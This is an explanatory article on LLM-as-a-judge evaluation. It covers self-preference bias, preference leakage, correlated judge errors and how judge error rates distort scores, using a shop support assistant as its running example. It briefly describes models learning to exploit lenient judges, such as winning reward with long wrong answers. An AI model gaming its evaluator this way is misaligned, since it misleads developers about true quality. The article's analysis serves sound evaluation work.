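# Using a strong language model as judge or oracle during development, and how this biases evaluation

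## What it means to let a strong model do the grading

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (LLM) grade text, usually text that another language model wrote. The grading model receives an output and instructions about what counts as good, sometimes with extra material such as a correct answer, and returns a score, a label or a preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name. Developers now rely on it for published benchmarks, daily product testing and training new models. But the grading model makes mistakes, and a developer who improves a system by following its grades builds those mistakes into the system, then evaluates the result with the same flawed grader.

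### Four terms and a support assistant

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website, using a small, cheap model. A customer writes that she bought headphones 40 days ago and wants a refund. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the assistant answers warmly and promises her the refund. Nobody at the shop has time to read thousands of such conversations a week, so the developer has a larger, stronger model read each one and mark it pass or fail.

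That stronger model is the judge. The ground truth is the verdict the developer wants the evaluation to capture, which here is the verdict an experienced support lead would give with the returns policy in front of her. In other projects it is a machine-checked result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The share of conversations the judge passes is a proxy score, because the developer uses it in place of the share the support lead would pass. If the judge overlooks the 30-day limit, the promised refund raises the proxy score but not the ground-truth score.

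An oracle is a model whose verdicts or answers the project treats as the truth, without checking them against a higher authority. The same model with the same prompt is an ordinary judge while the support lead re-grades a sample every week, and becomes an oracle when she stops. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automatic prompt improvement for contract review and code assessment, argues for demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor", so that its opinion is one input and mechanical checks it cannot override determine the final result. Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Experts often disagree with each other, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) puts "ground truth" in quotation marks when applying the term to human annotation.

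### Five places where a verdict enters a project

A developer can use a judge before training starts, to filter the training data. The shop has many old and machine-written support conversations, and the developer keeps the ones the judge passes for training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this filtering among the main uses of judges today. Some kinds of data can be checked more reliably by a program, though no such program exists for support replies. For part of the training data of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote solutions to problems, and Python programs discarded the wrong ones.

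In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the assistant towards replies with high rewards. Automatic checks can supply the reward only where the task has a checkable answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, gives this as the reason for training a judge and then optimising the model against it.

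A developer may also use the judge to choose between versions. The developer writes a new prompt for the assistant, runs the old and new versions on the same test conversations, and keeps whichever has the higher proxy score. The development loop is this process repeated many times. In Wahi's systems, another language model rewrites the prompts, so the loop can run without a person.

A strong model can also write the reference answers against which people or other judges grade. Wahi acknowledges doing this for a quality benchmark. Senior engineers scored 15 code directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their scores, on average, then labelled the other 39. Wahi's report argues against using a model as ground truth, but Wahi defends doing so here by saying the alternative was to have no benchmark at all.

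Finally, the judge produces the score published in the paper, the model card or the sales deck. A mistake there misleads readers but doesn't change the assistant, whereas a mistake in the filter or the reward does.

### One model in several places

Suppose the shop uses one strong model in all five places, and the model's instructions omit the returns policy, so it wrongly applies a 60-day limit. The filter keeps old conversations that promise late refunds and drops those that correctly refuse them. The reward is higher for responses that make the same promise. When two prompts are compared, the one that more reliably grants a refund on day 40 wins. The reference answer grants that refund too. The final score is therefore high, and it rises the more thoroughly the assistant has learned the error. The developer sees several results that agree, but they all depend on the same grader's error.

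Published research includes a milder version of this. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), one fixed release of OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answers earned a reward during training on factual questions. The same release then graded the trained model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The judge had the correct answer both times, which leaves much less room for error than in the shop's case, but it could still misjudge whether an answer matched. The paper warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct, and a model that had learned to exploit such a weakness in training would do the same on the benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded a second benchmark, so at least one score came from a model that had not assigned the training rewards.

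Developers can have a model grade its own writing without meaning to. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating machine-written reports, uses the term "circular judgments" for cases where the model that wrote a text also scores it, and points out that a shared underlying model or a similar prompt is enough to cause this. Checking the judge against another model does not necessarily help. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compares its judge with model-generated labels, and acknowledges that the judge has not been validated against the preferences of people who use Indian languages.

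Using separate models for development and grading takes some effort but is feasible. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which studies systems that answer from retrieved documents, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label the data behind the reward and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to grade the results. It also compared its reward model with human annotations on 100 samples and found a consistency of 0.91. However, the two Claude models come from the same company, and a judge may rate its own family's outputs too highly (self-preference, covered in the next section).

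### Forms of judging

The simplest judge returns a single score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to give a whole number from 0 to 9, put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and mark down any output crafted to win a high score. This method needs only one call per reply, but the meaning of a score such as 7 is less clear. Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to miss small differences between answers and to shift whenever the judge model changes.

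In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two replies or calls a tie. Small differences are easier to see side by side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the winner may still be bad, since both replies can promise the forbidden refund. The verdict can also depend on the order of the replies. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both ways in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Results from one form of grading don't always convert into another. Li and colleagues note that a reply that scores 5 can lose a direct comparison to one that scores 4, and that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Judges that rank a whole list at once can have the same problem.

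A rubric breaks the verdict into written criteria, often with a yes or no for each. In the headphones case, the criteria could be whether the reply states the 30-day limit, avoids promising money, and mentions what the customer can still do, such as make a warranty claim. The developer can see which criterion failed and dispute it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several defects in rubrics: missing criteria, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that favor worse replies, and near-duplicates that count one quality twice. These defects now affect training as well as testing, since developers have begun to use rubric scores as rewards.

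A judge can be given a reference answer to compare with. In *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about images, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference. It must accept valid variations and give a 1 to any answer containing remarks aimed at the judge. A reference can help a judge a great deal. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. When GPT-4 first solved each question itself and was then given its solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3. But because GPT-4 wrote the reference, any error in its solution was also in the answer key.

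All of these judges read a fixed text. If the assistant writes "I have refunded your order", a judge cannot tell from the transcript whether any money moved. A judge with tools can look up the order, rerun a program or open a web page before giving its verdict. You et al. call this agent-as-a-judge. They compared it with ordinary judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks leaned towards preferences between answers, where a tool may have little to look up.

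### Why developers do it, and how many do

Human grading is slow and costly. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues needed 58 graders, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes. That effort is reasonable for one study, but a developer who changes a prompt three times a day can't repeat it for every change. Waiting for real-world results can be worse. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams that run AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. For an agent used in insurance, feedback came only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or hold-ups in patient approvals.

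Another, more principled argument is that checking is often easier than doing. To write a good reply about the headphones, the assistant has to find the policy, apply it, keep the customer's goodwill and suggest an alternative, while a judge can catch the bad reply by comparing one promise with one line of policy. But the maths test shows that we can't assume checking is easier. GPT-4 misgraded at least one elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because it was misled by the wrong answers it was grading.

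In 2023, a comparison with human graders persuaded people that a strong model could do the grading. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the human experts' 85% of the time, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time. This led to the familiar summary that a strong model agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree among themselves. Those figures leave out ties and every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With both included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random verdicts would have given 33%. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models being compared were. It approached 100% when one was far better and fell to about 70% for the closest pairs, where a coin toss would have given 50%. A developer comparing two versions of a prompt is usually working with close pairs. GPT-4 is long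 out of date as a judge, but the reasons for reading these figures carefully still hold.

The practice has since become common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% used a model as judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge over the whole period, only 254 explicitly compared it with people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of work on multilingual settings and on languages with little training data, calls judging by model the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks, mostly in English, and found that many studies rely on a single judge.

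Companies seem a little more careful. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52% of deployed agents had a model judge, 74% had people checking outputs, and 39% had both, though only 31 respondents answered that question. *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey by LangChain, which sells agent software, drew 1,340 responses in late 2025. Among organisations that run evaluations, 53.3% used model judges and 59.8% used human review.

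### How a judge can be wrong

Agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the ground truth give the same verdict. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched their labels 92.67% of the time. High agreement alone can make a judge look better than it is. If nearly all of the shop's replies are good, a judge that passes everything will nearly always agree with the support lead, even though it catches none of the bad replies.

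Two further measures expose such a judge. The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a perfect true-positive rate and a true-negative rate of zero. The true-negative rate matters more to the shop, because every bad reply the judge passes promises somebody money.

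Judge bias is the average proxy score minus the average ground-truth score for a given system. Even a judge that errs often can have zero bias if it wrongly fails as many replies as it wrongly passes. Bias can also differ between systems. Overrating the old and new versions of the assistant equally doesn't distort the comparison between them, but if the judge overrates only the new one, the developer may ship a worse product.

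More data helps with random error but not with systematic error. A judge that passes a borderline reply one day and fails it the next is making random errors. These favour the system as often as they count against it, so over thousands of conversations they largely cancel. Systematic errors don't cancel, because they all shift the score in the same direction. A judge that always overlooks the 30-day limit will overlook it in the next ten thousand conversations too, and the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

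Zheng and colleagues found errors of this kind when they took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Running Claude-v1 again would not have removed this bias. A bias towards whichever answer comes first is easier to deal with, because a developer can randomise the order and turn the systematic error into a random one. Other biases can be detected only by comparing the judge with a different judge or a person, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses two judges from other model families to re-grade part of its results.

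Even random errors in a judge's scores cancel out only if nobody selects on those scores. A developer who tries forty prompts and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that the judge happened to overrate. Wahi, who ran such loops for months, reports that the search moves towards prompts whose scores are inflated by the evaluator's error, instead of averaging that error out. This is the start of over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Developers therefore need a holdout set of human-checked cases that they keep out of all tuning and selection.

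## Choosing a judge that does not favour the system being graded

A judge often overrates one system more than the others because the two are related. In the shop's case, they could be related in three ways. The developer may try out the strong model as the assistant and then have it grade its own replies. The assistant may run on a smaller model from the same company as the judge, so the two probably share a design and much of their training data. Or the assistant may be another company's model that the developer trained on replies written by the judge. The first two cases can lead to self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs or those of its model family. The third can lead to preference leakage, where a judge favours a system trained on data from itself or a related model. Developers can't always tell whether a judge and a system are related, since most companies don't disclose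 what they trained their models on.

### How far judges favour their own outputs

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so an experiment to show bias needs a ground truth that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks that a program can check. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The second was a set of 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests. Twelve models from five families produced the outputs, and the same twelve judged all of them, deciding whether each output followed each instruction or passed each test.

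The researchers then measured how often the judge passed items that an output had truly failed, which is one minus the true-negative rate. They divided a judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, or 38%, compared with 1.9% for code from unrelated models. The ratio between these two rates was about 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also favoured its own family, passing GPT-oss-120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. On IFEval the ratios were far smaller, from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two differed from 1 by more than chance would explain.

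These ratios are easy to misread without the error rates. GPT-5's code failed so few tests that the 128 wrong passes add only about 2 percentage points to its score. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 1.17, but it wrongly passed 79% of its own failed tests and 68% of those of unrelated models, so it is nearly useless for catching bugs. A developer who chose a judge purely for its lack of self-preference would have chosen Qwen3 235B, which had the lowest ratio, 0.83, but gave the right verdict on only 65% of tests.

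The shift in scores can be larger where no program can check the answer. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, some as subjective as tone. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for it, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than its general leniency would explain, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The Llama judges did not favour their own answers. The five voters came from the same families as the judges, so this reference probably understates the bias. When the researchers left the judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

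### Whether more capable judges are fairer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no sign that the strongest model is also the fairest judge. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a chat version of GPT-5 scored each answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order, and the choice counted only if it picked its own answer both times. Because a model might do this if it favours a certain style, whoever wrote the answer, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

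Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Models that wrote better answers were not fairer judges, and neither were models that judged more accurately. Of the thirteen models that could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

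The results also don't carry over well between model versions or tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-strongest self-preference of the 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers here but was too lenient with its own code in the LiveCodeBench experiment. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's bias using the same version and task they plan to use it for.

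A weakness of the design is that it used two models' scores to determine which answers were equal in quality. The two scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in just over half of cases, so the gap between them was often larger than the gap allowed for a tie. Three human experts sorted a set of deliberately difficult cases into groups of equal quality, and the automatic method matched their grouping on about 80% of pairs. Some of the measured favour may therefore reflect real differences in quality.

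### How much of it is bias

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. They tested 11 judges on maths, factual and programming questions with known answers, and each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it picked its own. The corresponding figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models on factual and programming questions were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more of the problems were also more accurate judges of them.

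In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own maths answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that, on 100 questions where only one of the two answers is right, the judge's own answer is right on 96. It picks its own answer on 93 of those 96 and on 3 of the other 4. Then 97% of the times it picks its own answer, that answer is correct, even though it has accepted three of its four mistakes.

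Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether even that 86% has anything to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. They took the questions a judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and had it vote again. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own wrong answer compared with the other model's. They re-ran four earlier studies this way, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the earlier method remained.

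Results varied widely around that average. Roughly half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant bias, while 44% showed none or a bias in the other direction. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior news summary than another model's. On MMLU, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote on average, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the control. For Llama 3.3 70B, 23 of 65 points remained. Each of these two MMLU results is based on fewer than 60 questions. The remaining bias was generally strongest in larger models and in the Qwen family.

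The control isn't perfect, because one wrong answer can be easier to recognise as wrong than another. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but noisier. Their judges were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the 10.4% figure may not hold for current models.

GPT-5's bias towards its own code remained after a comparable check. Pombal and colleagues took the tests that both GPT-5's program and another strong model's program had failed, so the bias cannot be explained by GPT-5 failing harder tests. As judge, GPT-5 was still 5 times as likely to pass its own program's failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 209 and 247 tests. GPT-oss-120B's bias was less robust. When the researchers compared programs within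 groups that were about equally hard to judge, its ratio fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 in two of the groups, where it could not be distinguished from no bias.

So some bias remains after both objections, but it is narrower than the early studies suggested. Some strong models, on some tasks, miss their own errors more often than comparable errors by other models. Because these models make few errors, the bias may barely change their average score, but it matters a great deal to a developer who needs the judge to find a strong system's rare mistakes.

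It's less clear why this happens. GPT-5 may respond to something familiar in its own code, or it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Recognition seems to play some part. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to identify.

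### When the system learned from the judge

A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style along with its knowledge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trained model (the student) therefore gets a better score when the model it learned from (the teacher) is the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The teachers then judged the students' answers to two sets of open-ended questions, comparing two students at a time.

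For each student, the researchers calculated how far its win rate rises when its own teacher judges:

excess = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The average is a student's mean win rate across the two teachers in the pair. A student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does has an average of 50%. Its excess is 20%, because 60% is 10 percentage points above the average, which is a fifth of 50%. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses.

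The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, each student would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The students of Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, but those of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%, and the Qwen students showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score measures only differences between two judges. If both rated the same style highly, each would favour both students and the score would stay at zero.

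Li and colleagues next took the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini outputs and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close version (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
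| Same family, older version (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

In the indirect case, one Mistral model was trained on the teacher's answers and then wrote new answers, which were used to train a fresh Mistral model. The extra step hardly weakened the effect. A developer who trains on an open model's outputs can therefore end up with a system favoured by a judge the developer has never used.

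The score depends heavily on how the student learns from the teacher. It was 23.6% when the student was trained to imitate the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices. Putting a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no leakage. In mixed training data, the score rose with the share of teacher-written answers, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

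The judges seem to favour their own students largely because of style. They did about as well as guessing when asked whether an answer came from their own student. But a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so each teacher had left recognisable traces in its student's answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Maths questions, where style matters less, showed the least leakage.

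The main experiment had no human verdicts, so these results don't show which judge was closer to the truth. A smaller test used comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly picked that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. The effect on a public ranking looks modest so far. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT-family outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes, a difference that could easily be chance with so few models.

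### When unrelated models make the same mistakes

A judge can also be too lenient with a system it has no connection to, if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop's policy counts the 30 days from delivery, but the assistant and the judge both count from the date of the order. The assistant refuses a valid refund, and the judge marks the refusal as correct. If each model misreads the policy in 10% of conversations, independently of the other, both will misread it in only 1%. If they misread it in the same conversations, the judge may miss all of these mistakes by the assistant.

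To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed something better than plain agreement. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right: if each gets 90% of questions right, they will both be right on 81% of them by chance. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

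CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from each model's probabilities for the options and averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more. If both models are 90% accurate on questions with ten options, expected agreement is about 81%. If they agree 90% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.47.

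The researchers then had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This was partly because better models resemble good judges, but the link remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

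More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with others in its group from different developers. Question difficulty explains little of the pattern, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The study covers multiple-choice tests and models released by early 2025, and it shows only a correlation. But if the trend has continued, a strong judge from another company is a less independent check than it appears.

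### What a developer can choose

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than both the assistant and the model that wrote its training data. There is good evidence for this. GPT-5 was far stricter with unrelated models' code than with its own family's, and leakage was strongest when the judge had generated the student's training data. But the judge also has to be competent. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 17% of the failed tests of unrelated models on average, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 58%. Replacing GPT-5 with Maverick to avoid self-preference could well miss more bugs than GPT-5 does when grading its own code. Chen and colleagues recommend first checking how well a candidate judge performs the task, since that predicts how well it will grade.

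Taking the majority vote of judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one judge's bias. When Pombal and colleagues had five judges from five families vote on the LiveCodeBench tests, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to having accurate judges on the panel. However, the regression they cite models the average bias of the individual judges, not the bias of the panel's verdict, so it gives little guidance on which judges to include.

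Voting improves on a single judge only to the extent that the judges err on different cases. Suppose five judges are each wrong on 20% of replies. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 6%. If they all err on the same replies, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as a single judge. Real panels fall between these extremes. Pombal and colleagues looked at LiveCodeBench tests that every model's program had failed, so any pass verdict was wrong. The judges wrongly passed the same tests more often than expected by chance. Shared errors also limit the technique of dropping criteria on which the judges disagree. This lowered self-preference on IFEval, but it leaves in every case where the judges are unanimous and wrong.

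Hiding who wrote an output is easy, and a developer should always do it, but it doesn't remove much of the bias described here. Chen and colleagues had hidden the authors' names when they found Qwen2.5-72B choosing its own wrong answers, and the teachers in the leakage experiment favoured students they could not identify. Rewriting the outputs to disguise their style is a stronger measure, but the results conflict. It roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, yet in the test with human labels, paraphrasing left GPT-4's bias slightly higher than before, at 18.7 points. Rewriting may also change the content the judge is supposed to grade.

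Developers can't count on a different prompt to fix the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. Using their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that this helped some models but made the Qwen models worse. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort didn't reduce its self-preference on IFEval. Having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity looks more promising. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models that Yang and colleagues tested.

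The last precaution is to use a different judge for the final score than the one used during development, because the developer has already tuned the assistant to that judge's verdicts. The final judge should be unrelated to the assistant, to the development judge and to the source of the training data. A newer version from the same company is a weak substitute, because closely related models still showed a leakage score of 8.9%. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* applies the same reasoning to public leaderboards, where the systems being ranked may use the judge internally, and recommends fresh human judgments of the current entries in every round. The shop's assistant needs human verdicts too, because a second judge that also counts the 30 days from the wrong date will confirm the first judge's score.

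## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

Suppose the support lead and the judge grade the same few hundred replies from the assistant. The developer can then calculate the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. From those rates and the share of replies that are actually good, the developer can predict the proxy score and how far it will be from that share.

### How two error rates distort a score

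Let b be the true pass rate (the share of replies the support lead would pass), p the true-positive rate and q the true-negative rate. The judge passes the good replies it recognises, which make up bp of all replies, and the bad replies it misses, which make up (1 − b)(1 − q). So:

observed pass rate = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

A judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25 passes 96% of good replies and fails only 25% of bad ones. If 70% of replies are good, the judge rightly passes 67.2% of all replies and wrongly passes 22.5%, for a proxy score of 89.7%. If the developer then raises the true pass rate to 80%, the proxy score rises to 91.8%, so a ten-point improvement appears as a gain of about two points. With 500 test replies per version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the developer could easily mistake a large improvement for noise.

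The judge multiplies every change in the true rate by p + q − 1, which is 0.21 here. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge, and a judge with a factor of 0 gives every system the same score.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates on a teaching task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true-negative rate, 53.5%, and the lowest true-positive rate, 83.8%. Its factor is therefore 0.37, so it separates valid from invalid feedback better than a typical judge in the study, even though it rejects more valid feedback.

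The agreement rate doesn't show that the judge misses most invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With that mix, a judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25 agrees with the human labels 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% for a judge that passes everything.

Leniency also distorts the scores of weak systems most. The same judge overrates a system that is right 70% of the time by 19.7 points, but one that is right 92.5% of the time by only 1.9, because a strong system produces few bad outputs for the judge to pass. The largest single error in Jain and colleagues' data, 17.6 points, was an underestimate, although they emphasise overestimation. One judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while people rated 92.8% of it as valid.

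### When the worse system scores higher

If p and q are the same for two systems, a lenient judge shrinks the gap between them but keeps them in the right order. The order can reverse when the rates differ:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 66% |
| True-positive rate | 95% | 97% |
| True-negative rate | 80% | 60% |
| Good replies passed, as a share of all replies | 66.5% | 64.0% |
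| Bad replies passed, as a share of all replies | 6.0% | 13.6% |
| Proxy score | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 84.4% |

System B is four points worse than A but gets a score five points higher, because its mistakes are harder for the judge to spot. B may write more fluently or come from the judge's own model family. A developer who looked only at agreement would see more than 84% for both systems and trust the judge's ranking. If A and B were two versions of the shop's assistant, a prompt that only made wrong answers more convincing would look like an improvement.

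The developer therefore needs error rates for each system, because rates measured on another system may not apply. Jain and colleagues relied on such rates in a method that estimates one fixed p and q per judge from labelled systems and uses them to predict the true rate of an unlabelled one. With five labelled models, their prediction for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 points. But all six models were strong, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid, so the test provides little evidence about systems that differ as much as A and B.

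### Rare harms

Some evaluations measure rare failures, such as an assistant giving one customer another customer's address. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 69% of its flags are false. If the developer then halves the number of harmful replies, the flagged rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%.

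*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a general formula for this. If f is the false-alarm rate, r the share of harmful items caught and θ the true share of harmful items, then for rare harms:

relative error ≈ f/θ − (1 − r + f)

In the example this is 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so the measured rate is 188% too high. Catching every harmful reply would raise the overestimate slightly, to 198%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would reduce it to about 10%. A developer who wants to know how common a rare harm is should therefore work on false alarms first. The paper adds that false alarms in content moderation are usually borderline material, so an inflated rate can still reflect content users dislike.

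*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations in scientific papers, shows that most of a model's flags can be wrong when faults are rare. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, which implies that it is only about twice as likely to flag a faulty citation as a sound one. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations, but less than 3% of their flags would be correct at that rate. Because the share of correct flags depends on how common faulty citations are, a benchmark with many of them can't show how many flags will be correct in use. It can still show which tool is best, because the ratio between a tool's detection rate and its false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how common the fault is.

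A judge with many false alarms can still be a good filter. In the shop's case, a person who reads the 288 flagged replies finds 90 of the 100 harmful ones without reading the other 9,712. But it would be a mistake to report the share of replies flagged, 2.88%, as the rate of harm, which is 1%.

### Judges of safety behaviour

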